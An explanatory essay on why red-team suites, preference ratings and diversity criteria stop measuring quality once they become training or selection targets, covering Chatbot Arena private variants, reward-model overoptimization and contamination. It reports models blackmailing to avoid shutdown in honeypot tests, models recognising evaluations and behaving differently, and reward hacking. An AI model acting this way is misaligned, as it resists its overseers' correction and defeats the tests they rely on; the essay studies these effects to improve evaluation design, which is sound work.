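# Why Red-Team Suites and Human Ratings Become Targets Once They Are Visible, and How to Design Evaluations That Resist It

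## Red-team suites, human ratings and diversity criteria as measures

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Before releasing a new model, its developer wants to know whether it is safe and useful. Developers can't measure either quality directly, so they rely on proxies, which are scores that stand in for it.

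Three proxies matter here. A red-team suite is a stored collection of adversarial prompts or scenarios, with a scoring rule, that testers run to check whether a model misbehaves. A preference rating is a person's judgement of which of two answers is better, or of how good one answer is. The person giving it is called a rater, and may be a paid worker or an ordinary user who votes. A diversity criterion is a rule or score that rewards variety within a set of tests or answers, so that a large suite does not consist mostly of near-copies of the same prompt.

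Red-team suites, human ratings and diversity criteria share a weakness. Once a measure is visible to the developer, the training process or the model itself, the score can rise while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats benchmark scores, reward signals and safety metrics as related cases of this measurement problem, but does not claim that every observed failure has the same cause.

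### How developers train a model, and where the measures enter

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet a good assistant. So developers collect conversations that contain the kind of answer they want and fine-tune the model to imitate them.

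The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. An automatic check can supply the reward for a programming task. Judging tone or helpfulness requires people's opinions, but people are far too slow to score every answer produced during training. Developers usually collect a limited number of preference ratings instead and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model's predictions then serve as the reward.

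Post-training consists of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers increasingly use it to seek gains in capability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the International AI Safety Report. It is also the stage at which scores directly affect the model. The optimisation pressure on a score is how strongly training or selection pushes towards higher values of that score.

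Preference ratings influence a model during training through the reward model. After training, public websites collect ratings as votes, with visitors choosing the better of two answers from unnamed models, and publish a ranking.

The red-team suite is usually run later, as a check before release. Red-teaming in general is interactive. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes testers who try to "break" a system and adjust as they go. Testing is called adaptive red-teaming when people or models change their attempts in response to what the tested model does. A suite is more convenient but less flexible. It runs the same prompts through every candidate model and reports a figure such as the attack success rate, the share of tests that the model failed. CSET's survey covered 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly against a model. Over half of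 those 18 used an AI system to score the answers, and none had explicit provision for human scoring. The survey found no assurances in the tools' documentation that these scorers were reliable, so people deciding whether to release a model may be relying on AI-generated scores of unknown reliability.

Developers also run some suites during training. For its tests of catastrophic risk, Anthropic generally evaluates several snapshots of a model during training, then judges the release candidate together with the trend across the earlier snapshots. This is a sensible way to catch problems early, but it also means that people see scores while they can still change the model.

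A diversity criterion applies when the suite is being built. CSET asks designers to decide whether they care more about depth, meaning specific and highly optimised tests, or breadth, meaning coverage and volume. Its example is a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. A team with lockpicks will learn about the locks, but not whether someone could talk an employee into opening the door. A diversity criterion is a rule meant to ensure breadth, and somebody has to choose whether "different" refers to a prompt's wording, its topic or the attack technique.

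### A refund assistant

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer customers. The shop refunds any purchase within thirty days and repairs faulty goods after that. The assistant should tell customers these rules and must never invent others. It can cause harm even if nobody attacks it. CSET describes a similar case, in which a general chatbot gives false legal information to users who do not know it is false and act on it.

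The shop's red-team suite has 400 prompts in which customers plead, argue or misquote the rules. An answer fails if it promises a refund the policy does not allow. Twelve answers fail, so the attack success rate is 3%. The shop wants to know how often the assistant invents a rule for real customers, and this rate is a proxy for that.

In preference rating, a rater might compare two replies to a customer whose kettle broke after forty days. One apologises and promises a refund. The other explains that the refund period has passed and offers a repair. The rater does not have the shop's policy, and the first reply is more pleasant to read. If enough raters choose the first reply, the reward model will score such promises highly and training will produce more of them.

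The testers then decide that 400 prompts are too few, so they have a model write more, with a diversity criterion that rejects any prompt sharing too many words with an existing one. Complaints about a kettle, a raincoat and a pair of headphones all pass because they share few words, even though they test the same thing. The assistant's weakness may be gifts that somebody else paid for, which no prompt covers.

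### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, a name that comes from monetary economics. In the early 1970s central banks began to use the quantity of money to guide policy. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily, and hoped to control inflation by controlling that measure. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down. This was partly because of the oil shock and other upheavals, but the breakdown was worst for the measures that the authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law that an observed statistical relationship "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

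In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a central-banking blog, Goodhart calls his original remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He adds that authorities that have set a target want to show that they met it, and may hold back when they notice others manipulating the result. A developer that tests its own model is in a similar position, since it trains the model, reads the score and wants to release the model. In-house testing is also normal practice. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its Claude Opus 5 evaluations itself, with outside testers adding some.

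*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that the American social psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a similar law, arguably before Goodhart. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it will be subject to "corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the processes it was meant to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was a schools experiment in Texarkana, in which private contractors taught children who had fallen behind and were paid according to the children's gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, and argued in their defence that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that test. Campbell reported that most people thought this scandalous, but that they still debated whether a contractor should be allowed to drill pupils on similar items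 from other tests. Developers face much the same question when they train on prompts that closely resemble their own red-team prompts.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from *'Improving ratings'*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is catchier than Goodhart's sentence but also stronger, because he wrote only of a tendency. The weaker version is the better guide. Manheim and Garrabrant tie the importance of these effects to how much power is directed at the proxy, which implies that a suite under light pressure can stay informative for some time.

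### Four forms of the law

Manheim and Garrabrant use "Goodhart effect" for any case in which optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they distinguish four mechanisms.

The *regressional* form requires only an imperfect proxy. Selecting for a high score selects partly for quality and partly for error in the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. If the shop tests twenty versions of its assistant and keeps the one with the best suite score, that version is probably both good and lucky, and it will invent rules with customers somewhat more often than its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this form cannot be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest to beat. Both can be right, since a tester can expect the gap and lower the score to account for it, but cannot remove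 it. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's original list, would rather leave this form out, arguing that the law is about things going unexpectedly wrong rather than ordinary error.

In the *extremal* form, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary versions of the refund assistant, those that say less about refunds also invent less. But strong enough selection favors a version that refuses to discuss refunds at all, which never fails the suite but can't help a customer who is owed one. This form is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change can be abrupt.

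The *causal* form arises when someone acts on a feature that correlated with quality without causing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then yields longer answers that are no better. In the shop, correct replies often link to the policy page because their writers had looked up the rule. Rewarding the link teaches the assistant to put one under an invented rule.

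In the *adversarial* form, another agent with its own goals responds to the measure. The usual example, which may be legend, comes from colonial India, where the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people started breeding them. In the shop's case, a contractor paid by suite score might get hold of the 400 prompts and write a stock reply to each.

These forms often occur together, and it is rarely possible to tell them apart from a score alone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* expected the causal form to look much like the regressional one in its own experiments. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore treat the four as candidate explanations and ask for evidence of the mechanism before applying a label. If the shop's suite score improves while complaints do not, the shop knows that its proxy has drifted but not why. How far a score drifts under a given amount of pressure is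 a mathematical question that has been partly answered.

### Four ways a measure becomes visible

A test is visible if the developer has access to its content or a close likeness of it, or if either enters training. A test is held out if the developer does not use it to train the model or to choose between candidate models. Leakage is any route by which information about a held-out test, including its published scores, reaches the people who build or train the model.

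The simplest way a suite becomes a target is that the developer reads it. An engineer sees that the assistant failed the kettle prompt, adds an instruction about kettles and runs the suite again. The prompt now passes, but nobody knows how the assistant handles the raincoat. Even an engineer who sees only total scores can try ten versions and keep the one that scores highest. The incentive can be large. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. The paper also notes that benchmarks now figure in regulation such as the EU AI Act, which gives companies another reason to care about their scores.

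A test can also enter the training data, which researchers call contamination. If the shop publishes its 400 prompts with model answers, web crawlers may collect them for the next round of pretraining. Less obviously, a model that has already learned the prompts may produce very similar ones when it writes synthetic training data for its successor. According to the surveys that Ulurmak and Kurban review, contamination can make a model seem to generalise better than it does.

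Sometimes the measure is used as the reward, so it can shape the model even if the model never sees the test as text. If the shop trains its assistant against the automatic scorer from its own suite, every update favours whatever the scorer marks highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake. If the scorer misses promises phrased as "I'm sure we can sort out your money", the assistant will drift towards that phrase. A reward model built from preference ratings has the same effect.

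None of this requires anyone to cheat. The engineer was fixing a bug, the crawler collected a public page, and the training procedure raised the score it was set up to raise. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise trace some causal failures to a "simple lack of foresight". An auditor who looks only for bad faith will miss most of the ways a suite becomes a worse measure. It is more useful to ask who has read the prompts, where copies are stored, and which scores were used in training or in choosing a model.

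Finally, the model may infer that it is facing a test. A customer with order number 12345 who asks three policy questions in flawless grammar looks little like the shop's usual traffic. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or only internal, that it is being tested. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, AAP's release announcing that report, states that some models can now tell evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly. An assistant that followed the rules whenever it recognised a test, but improvised with real customers, would pass the shop's suite even if no engineer had read a prompt and no prompt had entered training.

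## How selection and training pull a score away from what it measures

A developer can estimate part of this drift before it happens. The simplest part comes from selection alone, when the developer tests several versions of a model and keeps the one that scores highest, without training any of them on the test.

### Picking the best of several noisy scores

Suppose that N versions are equally good, and that each score is the true value plus a random error with standard deviation s. The scores are right on average, but the highest one is also the luckiest. If the errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the best score exceeds the truth on average by these amounts:

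| Versions tested | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess | 0.6s | 1.2s | 1.5s | 2.0s | 2.2s | 2.5s |

The excess grows slowly with N. Going from 10 versions to 100 adds only about one s. But the excess is proportional to s, so using four times as many test items halves both.

Suppose the refund shop has ten versions of its assistant, and each truly fails 3% of the time. On 400 prompts, each version fails about twelve, give or take 3.4. If the shop picks the version with the fewest failures, that version will have failed about seven, and the shop will report a failure rate of 1.7% for an assistant that is no better than the other nine. The real gap is probably a little smaller, because versions built from the same base model tend to fail on the same prompts, which moves their scores up or down together.

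Real versions also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If true quality varies between versions with standard deviation t, a fraction t²/(s² + t²) of the lead is real and the rest is luck. When t equals s, the shop should expect half of the improvement it sees to be real. A public dispute in 2025 was largely about the size of this fraction.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

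Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, is the best-known website that ranks models by visitors' votes. It converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry method, which estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom, much like a chess rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some providers had tested many variants under anonymous labels and then published a score only for the one they released. They counted 27 private variants from Meta between January and March 2025, all shortly before its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google in the same period. Including the separate leaderboard for vision models, Meta's total was 43. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the study began with their suspicion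 that the site was showing Cohere's model too rarely.

The paper provides data for estimating s. In March 2025 the researchers submitted one model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice, without telling the site that the entries were identical. The entries scored 1052 and 1069, each with an uncertainty interval of roughly 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. If these are the usual 95% intervals, s is about 10 points. The best of 27 equally good variants would then overshoot by about 20 points, and the best of ten by about 15.

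LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly replied that the two intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. With s at 10, two identical entries should differ by about 11 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a provider benefits from noise if it can keep the higher score and discard the lower one, so the reply does not answer the complaint. The researchers also entered two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Noise alone would rarely produce a gap that wide, so some of the difference is probably real.

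LMArena has a stronger case against the simulation. Singh and colleagues give two incompatible figures for the simulated benefit of private testing, about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. By the table above, the larger gain requires scores with a standard deviation of 65 points, and the smaller requires 27. Both are far above the sampling noise, so most of the simulated gain must come from variants that are actually stronger. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the arena's side, likewise objects that the simulation confuses choosing a better model with getting lucky. Using real arena data, LMArena put the effect of luck at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. A rough check gives a similar answer. If the models are evenly matched and each vote is close to a coin flip, s is about 6 points after 3,000 votes,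 and the best of 50 should overshoot by about 14.

So luck was probably worth between 10 and 20 points, which is enough to pass several close rivals but far less than 100. Any larger gain has to come from variants that voters really do prefer. LMArena considers this appropriate, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That argument holds only to the extent that voters' preferences track quality. Where they don't, selecting among 27 variants optimises for a proxy, and collecting more votes will not correct the result. Meta customised a Llama 4 variant for human preference, and that variant reached the top of the ranking, but Meta released a different model. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed that the arena's first replies did not address the cherry-picking, and asked for a note beside each top score listing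 how many variants the provider had tried and how they had scored.

LMArena has since changed its policy, though less than the critics wanted. Singh and colleagues asked the site to forbid providers from withdrawing scores and to set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time. LMArena first planned that if a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the score would be marked as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. It adopted a broader rule. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) states that from 18 September 2025, any model a provider had tested anonymously would carry a "preliminary" tag until it had collected enough fresh votes. The policy that Arena (2026) last updated on 30 April keeps this tag. For models that appear on the site before their public release, it also requires written confirmation that the provider will release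 the identical model. It still allows multiple private variants "subject to our system's constraints", without stating a limit. Only publicly available models are listed, so the losing variants' scores stay unpublished. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows no new limit up to late October.

Fresh votes can correct a score inflated by luck, because the provider did not use them to choose the model. The correction is slow if the site pools them with the old votes. For example, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones would leave about 60% of the original excess. Fresh votes do not correct a score that is inflated because the model has learned what voters like.

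### Training against a reward model

Unlike selection, which can only choose among existing versions, training creates new ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI, is the classic measurement of where training against a reward model leads. It used models of the GPT-3 generation, but later work still starts from its curves.

Human ratings were too expensive for this, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores the "gold" reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. Next, they optimised a language model against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and measured how the gold reward changed. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and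 the proxy selects the one it scores highest, with no further training.

To compare light and heavy optimisation, the researchers needed a measure of how far a model had moved from its starting point. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer that the optimised model might write, take the logarithm of the answer's probability under the optimised model divided by its probability under the original model, then average over the optimised model's answers. The result is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. For best-of-n it depends only on n, and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. The curves are simplest in terms of d, the square root of this divergence:

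- for best-of-n, the gold reward is d(a − b d)
- for reinforcement learning, the gold reward is d(a − b log d)

The reward is zero for the original model. The coefficient a describes how fast optimisation raises the reward at first, and b describes how strongly further optimisation lowers it. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, best-of-n gives the following results.

| d | Answers to choose from (n) | Gold reward |
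|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 148 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers is no better here than choosing from six. The proxy score keeps rising throughout the table, so a developer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results up to 60,000.

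With the same two numbers, the reinforcement learning curve would peak much later, at a d of about 20, and decline more gently. This does not make reinforcement learning safer, because the fitted values of a and b differ between the methods and reinforcement learning uses far more divergence to achieve the same gain. The paper warns against using KL divergence to compare methods for this reason.

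Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, and more labels also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so the larger model did not exploit the proxy any sooner. Surprisingly, a KL penalty, a standard precaution that lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point, had the same effect in these experiments as stopping early. It did not improve the gold reward available at a given divergence, though the researchers suspected that this depended on their settings. Retraining the reward model on new ratings looked more promising. If developers do this at k points along the way, the formula predicts an extra gain of b d log k, assuming a and b stay the same each time.

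The study's main weakness is that it uses a gold reward model in place of people. Its curves therefore show how one reward model drifts from another, and they leave out the further gap between what raters choose and what they want.

Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of this curve and identified factors that affect it. Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

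The 2022 experiments found no clean rule for the effect of more ratings, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a permitted divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller. The gain therefore rises linearly with d until d reaches about √(log M), after which further optimisation adds nothing and risks a decline. Ignoring constants, that limit is about 2.6 for a thousand comparisons and 3.7 for a million, so a developer who collects a million ratings instead of a thousand can expect roughly 40% more improvement. The researchers tested values of M from 600 to 300,000, and the rule explained at least 95% of the variation in nearly every setting. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for their smallest proxy, so the steeply diminishing returns are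 better established than the exact square root. As in the 2022 experiments, the ratings came from a model instead of people, in this case one with 70 billion parameters.

Training can also produce disappointing results when the model hasn't exploited its reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a model can settle for a long time near a bad answer that earns only a middling reward, which stalls true quality until the model finds something better. In that case, the developer should fix the reward for that answer, and stopping training earlier would not help.

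### Why rare, very large errors are worse

Normally distributed errors that are independent of quality cannot produce the downturn in these curves. With such errors, a higher score always means higher expected quality, though the increase is smaller than the score suggests. One possible explanation for the downturn is the shape of the error distribution at the extreme.

An error distribution is light-tailed if the probability of very large errors falls at least exponentially with their size, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly. An extremely high score means that either the answer is very good or the scorer made a very large error. If the errors are light-tailed, very large ones are so rare that real quality must be part of the explanation, whereas if they are heavy-tailed, a single large error is enough to explain the score.

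The quality that a high score implies can depend heavily on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a score is true quality plus an independent error, where quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error has mean 0 and variance 3. If the errors are normal, an answer that scores 10 has an expected quality of 2.5, and one that scores 20 has an expected quality of 5. If the errors instead follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has the same variance but heavier tails, the expected quality is about 0.4 at a score of 10 and only 0.2 at a score of 20. With these heavy-tailed errors, expected quality falls as the score rises past a certain point.

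Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty cannot guard against this. If the scorer overrates certain rare answers by an enormous amount t, a model that gives such an answer with probability c/t raises its average reward by about c, however large t is. Because the errors are heavy-tailed, the original model already gives these answers often enough that the divergence needed to reach that probability shrinks towards zero as t grows. The reward can therefore rise without limit while the model stays almost identical to the original and becomes no more useful. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty keeps improving the model.

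The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed, and a search for token sequences with extreme rewards found nothing worth exploiting. That is reassuring, but it doesn't explain the 2022 downturn. They suspect that the independence assumption fails, because the answers that a reward model overrates most may also be bad ones.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out how this affects best-of-n when true quality has an upper limit. If the scorer's errors are normal and independent of quality, choosing from more answers keeps helping. If the tail of the errors falls exponentially, the benefit levels off, and if the tail is heavy, quality eventually returns to that of a randomly chosen answer. When errors depend on quality, best-of-n can do worse than a random pick even if every error is normal, because a scorer that is most erratic on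 poor answers gives its very highest scores mainly to those answers.

They then looked for such failures in 65 combinations of a task and a real reward model, using answers whose correctness they could check. In six combinations, all of which involved writing code, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than the average answer. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, correctness was highest when the model chose between two programs and fell by about 6 percentage points when it chose among 32. With another, InternLM2-7B, correctness fell from the start, and the loss reached 17 points. Heavy damage at the top of the scale thus seems uncommon but concentrated in coding tasks, and an average over all tasks could easily hide it.

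Any team with some verified answers can therefore sort them by score, check whether the top group is really better than the rest, and limit n if it is not. On the six bad combinations, a limit chosen this way recovered about 9 percentage points compared with always choosing from 32. However, an ordinary measure of how well the reward model ranks answers predicted trouble almost as well. A defect confined to the top 1% of scores also has little effect until n approaches 100, so a small sample is a poor guide to heavier optimisation.

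According to results reviewed in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the effect of a heavy-tailed error depends on how its tail compares with the goal's. Optimisation stays useful if extreme successes are more common than extreme mistakes, but becomes useless and then harmful as the balance shifts. Developers can also change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, which limits how much weight a model can move onto rare answers with extreme rewards. For a broad class of reward distributions, this stops the proxy reward from growing without bound, but it does not guarantee better answers.

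### Learning the items and learning the type of task

Besides noise and scorer mistakes, a score can drift because the model has learned the test, even when the scorer is accurate. The model may have learned only the items, like a refund assistant that passes the kettle prompt but fails the raincoat one. If the shop instead trained the assistant on thousands of invented refund complaints, none of them from the suite, it would handle the raincoat prompt too but would still have learned nothing about delivery disputes.

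The second kind of learning is often legitimate. If customers mostly ask about refunds, the shop should want a model trained on refund questions. This learning causes problems when people read the score as evidence of something broader, or use it to compare models with different amounts of such training.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) named this problem in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They compared older and newer language models on two standard benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Newer models scored higher than older ones pretrained with the same amount of computing. But when the researchers gave every model the same extra practice on the relevant type of question, this advantage largely disappeared, which showed that much of the apparent progress came from differences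 in preparation. They recommend giving all the models the same practice before testing them, which is practical for anyone who can fine-tune the models.

Chatbot Arena allows both kinds of learning, because providers receive the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the arena's data. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word the following month. To estimate how much such data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters three times, changing only the share of arena data in the training mixture. They tested the results on ArenaHard, which consists of 500 difficult prompts from the arena, and had GPT-4o judge each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B. The model won 23.5% of the comparisons when trained on no arena data, 42.7% when the share was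 30%, and 49.9% when it was 70%. The gain did not carry over to MMLU, a different type of test, on which the same three models scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

LMArena objected that this experiment involved no human votes and that ArenaHard, unlike the arena, is a fixed set of prompts. The paper had relied on a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and arena rankings. That correlation is weaker support than it looks, because two measures that agree across existing models can diverge once someone trains a model to do well on one of them. The experiment is good evidence that training on arena prompts more than doubles the win rate on similar prompts, but we don't know how many places a model would gain on the public ranking.

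### Tests that survived years of reuse

In image classification, a test that thousands of researchers had used for a decade still had value, although on this account it should have been nearly worthless.

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures that much of the field had used to measure progress. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could, then ran existing models on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

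The models kept almost the same order on the new pictures, and a one-point gain on the old test corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old pictures, the later improvements should have shrunk or vanished on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced most of the drop in ImageNet accuracy to a subtle bias in how the new pictures were selected, leaving about 3.6 of 11.7 points unexplained.

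Similarly, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) found little evidence of substantial overfitting across more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Competitors repeatedly submit predictions and see their score on one part of the test data, while a separate, hidden part decides the final ranking. If repeated submissions had led them to overfit to the visible part, their scores should have dropped on the hidden part.

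The best-of-N calculation helps to explain these strong results. The reused ImageNet test has 50,000 pictures. For a model that is right 75% of the time, s is about 0.2 percentage points, so the best score among 1,000 equally good models would exceed their true accuracy by only about 0.6 points. People who adjust their models in response to each score can inflate scores by more than this. But *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) found that image classifiers make many of the same mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance and picking the best one inflates the score less.

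Language model evaluations lack several of the conditions behind this result. Many suites have only a few hundred prompts, so s is far larger. ImageNet researchers mostly trained on the same official training set, and Kaggle competitors never saw the test labels. Language model developers choose their own training data, much of it from the web, so it can accidentally include test items, and developers can deliberately add practice on the test's type of task. A picture of a dog also has a fixed label that the classifier can't influence, whereas a free-text answer is scored by a rater, a reward model or an AI judge, and training can teach a model to exploit the mistakes of all three.

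The image and Kaggle studies tested only whether progress on old items carries over to new items of the same type, and it did. A safety evaluation usually has to generalize further, from a few hundred written scenarios to whatever real users will do. The ImageNet results give some reason for caution, because even a careful attempt to collect more pictures of the same kind changed the scores by over ten points.

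The number of times a developer has run a suite is therefore weak evidence, by itself, for an auditor judging how distorted the score is. Two hundred runs on 50,000 items may barely distort it if nothing is fed back into training, while ten runs on 400 prompts can nearly halve the reported failure rate by luck alone. A single round of training on the failures can lower the rate by even more.

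## Red-team suites: repairing a failure or learning the test

When a red-team suite exposes a failure, the team can train on the failing prompts, or on new ones like them, to try to improve the model. Or it can keep the failing prompts out of training, so that the next run still shows how the model behaves on prompts it hasn't been trained on. The same prompt can't serve both purposes well. The refund shop would like to fix all twelve of its failures before customers run into them. But if it trains on all twelve, it has none left for checking whether the assistant has stopped inventing rules or has only learned twelve answers.

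How much this matters depends on how widely a repair works beyond the prompts used to make it. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of one repair.

### Anthropic's repair of the blackmail failure

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in invented workplace scenarios. In the best-known one, a model about to be shut down finds evidence of an affair in the emails of the person responsible for the shutdown, and can use it for blackmail. Testers call such a scenario a honeypot because it tempts the model to misbehave. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

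Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the failure mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models was ordinary chat, whereas in the honeypots the model works on its own and uses tools. They then compared ways to close the gap, mostly by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had pretrained before publishing the scenarios, so the model could not have read about them. The main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypots, which offered chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. As a held-out check, they used Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of bad behaviour.

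The researchers first trained on scenarios that closely resembled the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, and the researchers trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave, roughly 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, even though every example showed the right conduct in a situation almost identical to the test. Using scores from Anthropic's own reward model to choose the transcripts worked even less well. The researchers suspect that this reward model was poor at recognising good behaviour in such settings.

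Changing the responses helped far more. The researchers gave Claude an instruction about values, such as honesty or respect for rules, while it wrote the responses, then deleted the instruction before training. The assistant in these transcripts still declined to misbehave, but it now discussed its ethical reasons. Training on the best version cut misbehaviour to about 3%, and increasing the data to about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

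Misbehaviour nearly disappeared on the honeypots, but the held-out assessment did not show a matching improvement. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

They got a better result from data that looked much less like the test. In the "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this matched the 1% result with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did best of those compared on the assessment's overall measure of misaligned behaviour. Dissimilar data was not enough by itself. Misbehaviour was 19% without the dataset's final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. In separate experiments, training on documents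 about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

The researchers tried many versions of their datasets and compared them by honeypot score. This weakens the evidence, because the honeypots influenced the choice between models and so were not a held-out test. Luck in that choice is unlikely to explain a fall from 22% to 1%, but the broader assessment is the better reason to prefer the advice data.

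Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the later Claude 4.6 models. According to the system card quoted in *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, a blog post from the day of that model's release, Opus 4.5 had no training on honeypot-like prompts. The models differ in other ways too, so this is not a controlled comparison. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the original evaluation. These include Haiku 4.5, which trained on near-copies of the evaluation, and models that did not, so the score can't be used to tell them apart.

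Kutasov and colleagues think training on the tested distribution is sensible for some narrow problems, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to drop its safety rules). But they regard blackmail as a symptom of a much broader problem, and expect direct training to remove only the symptom.

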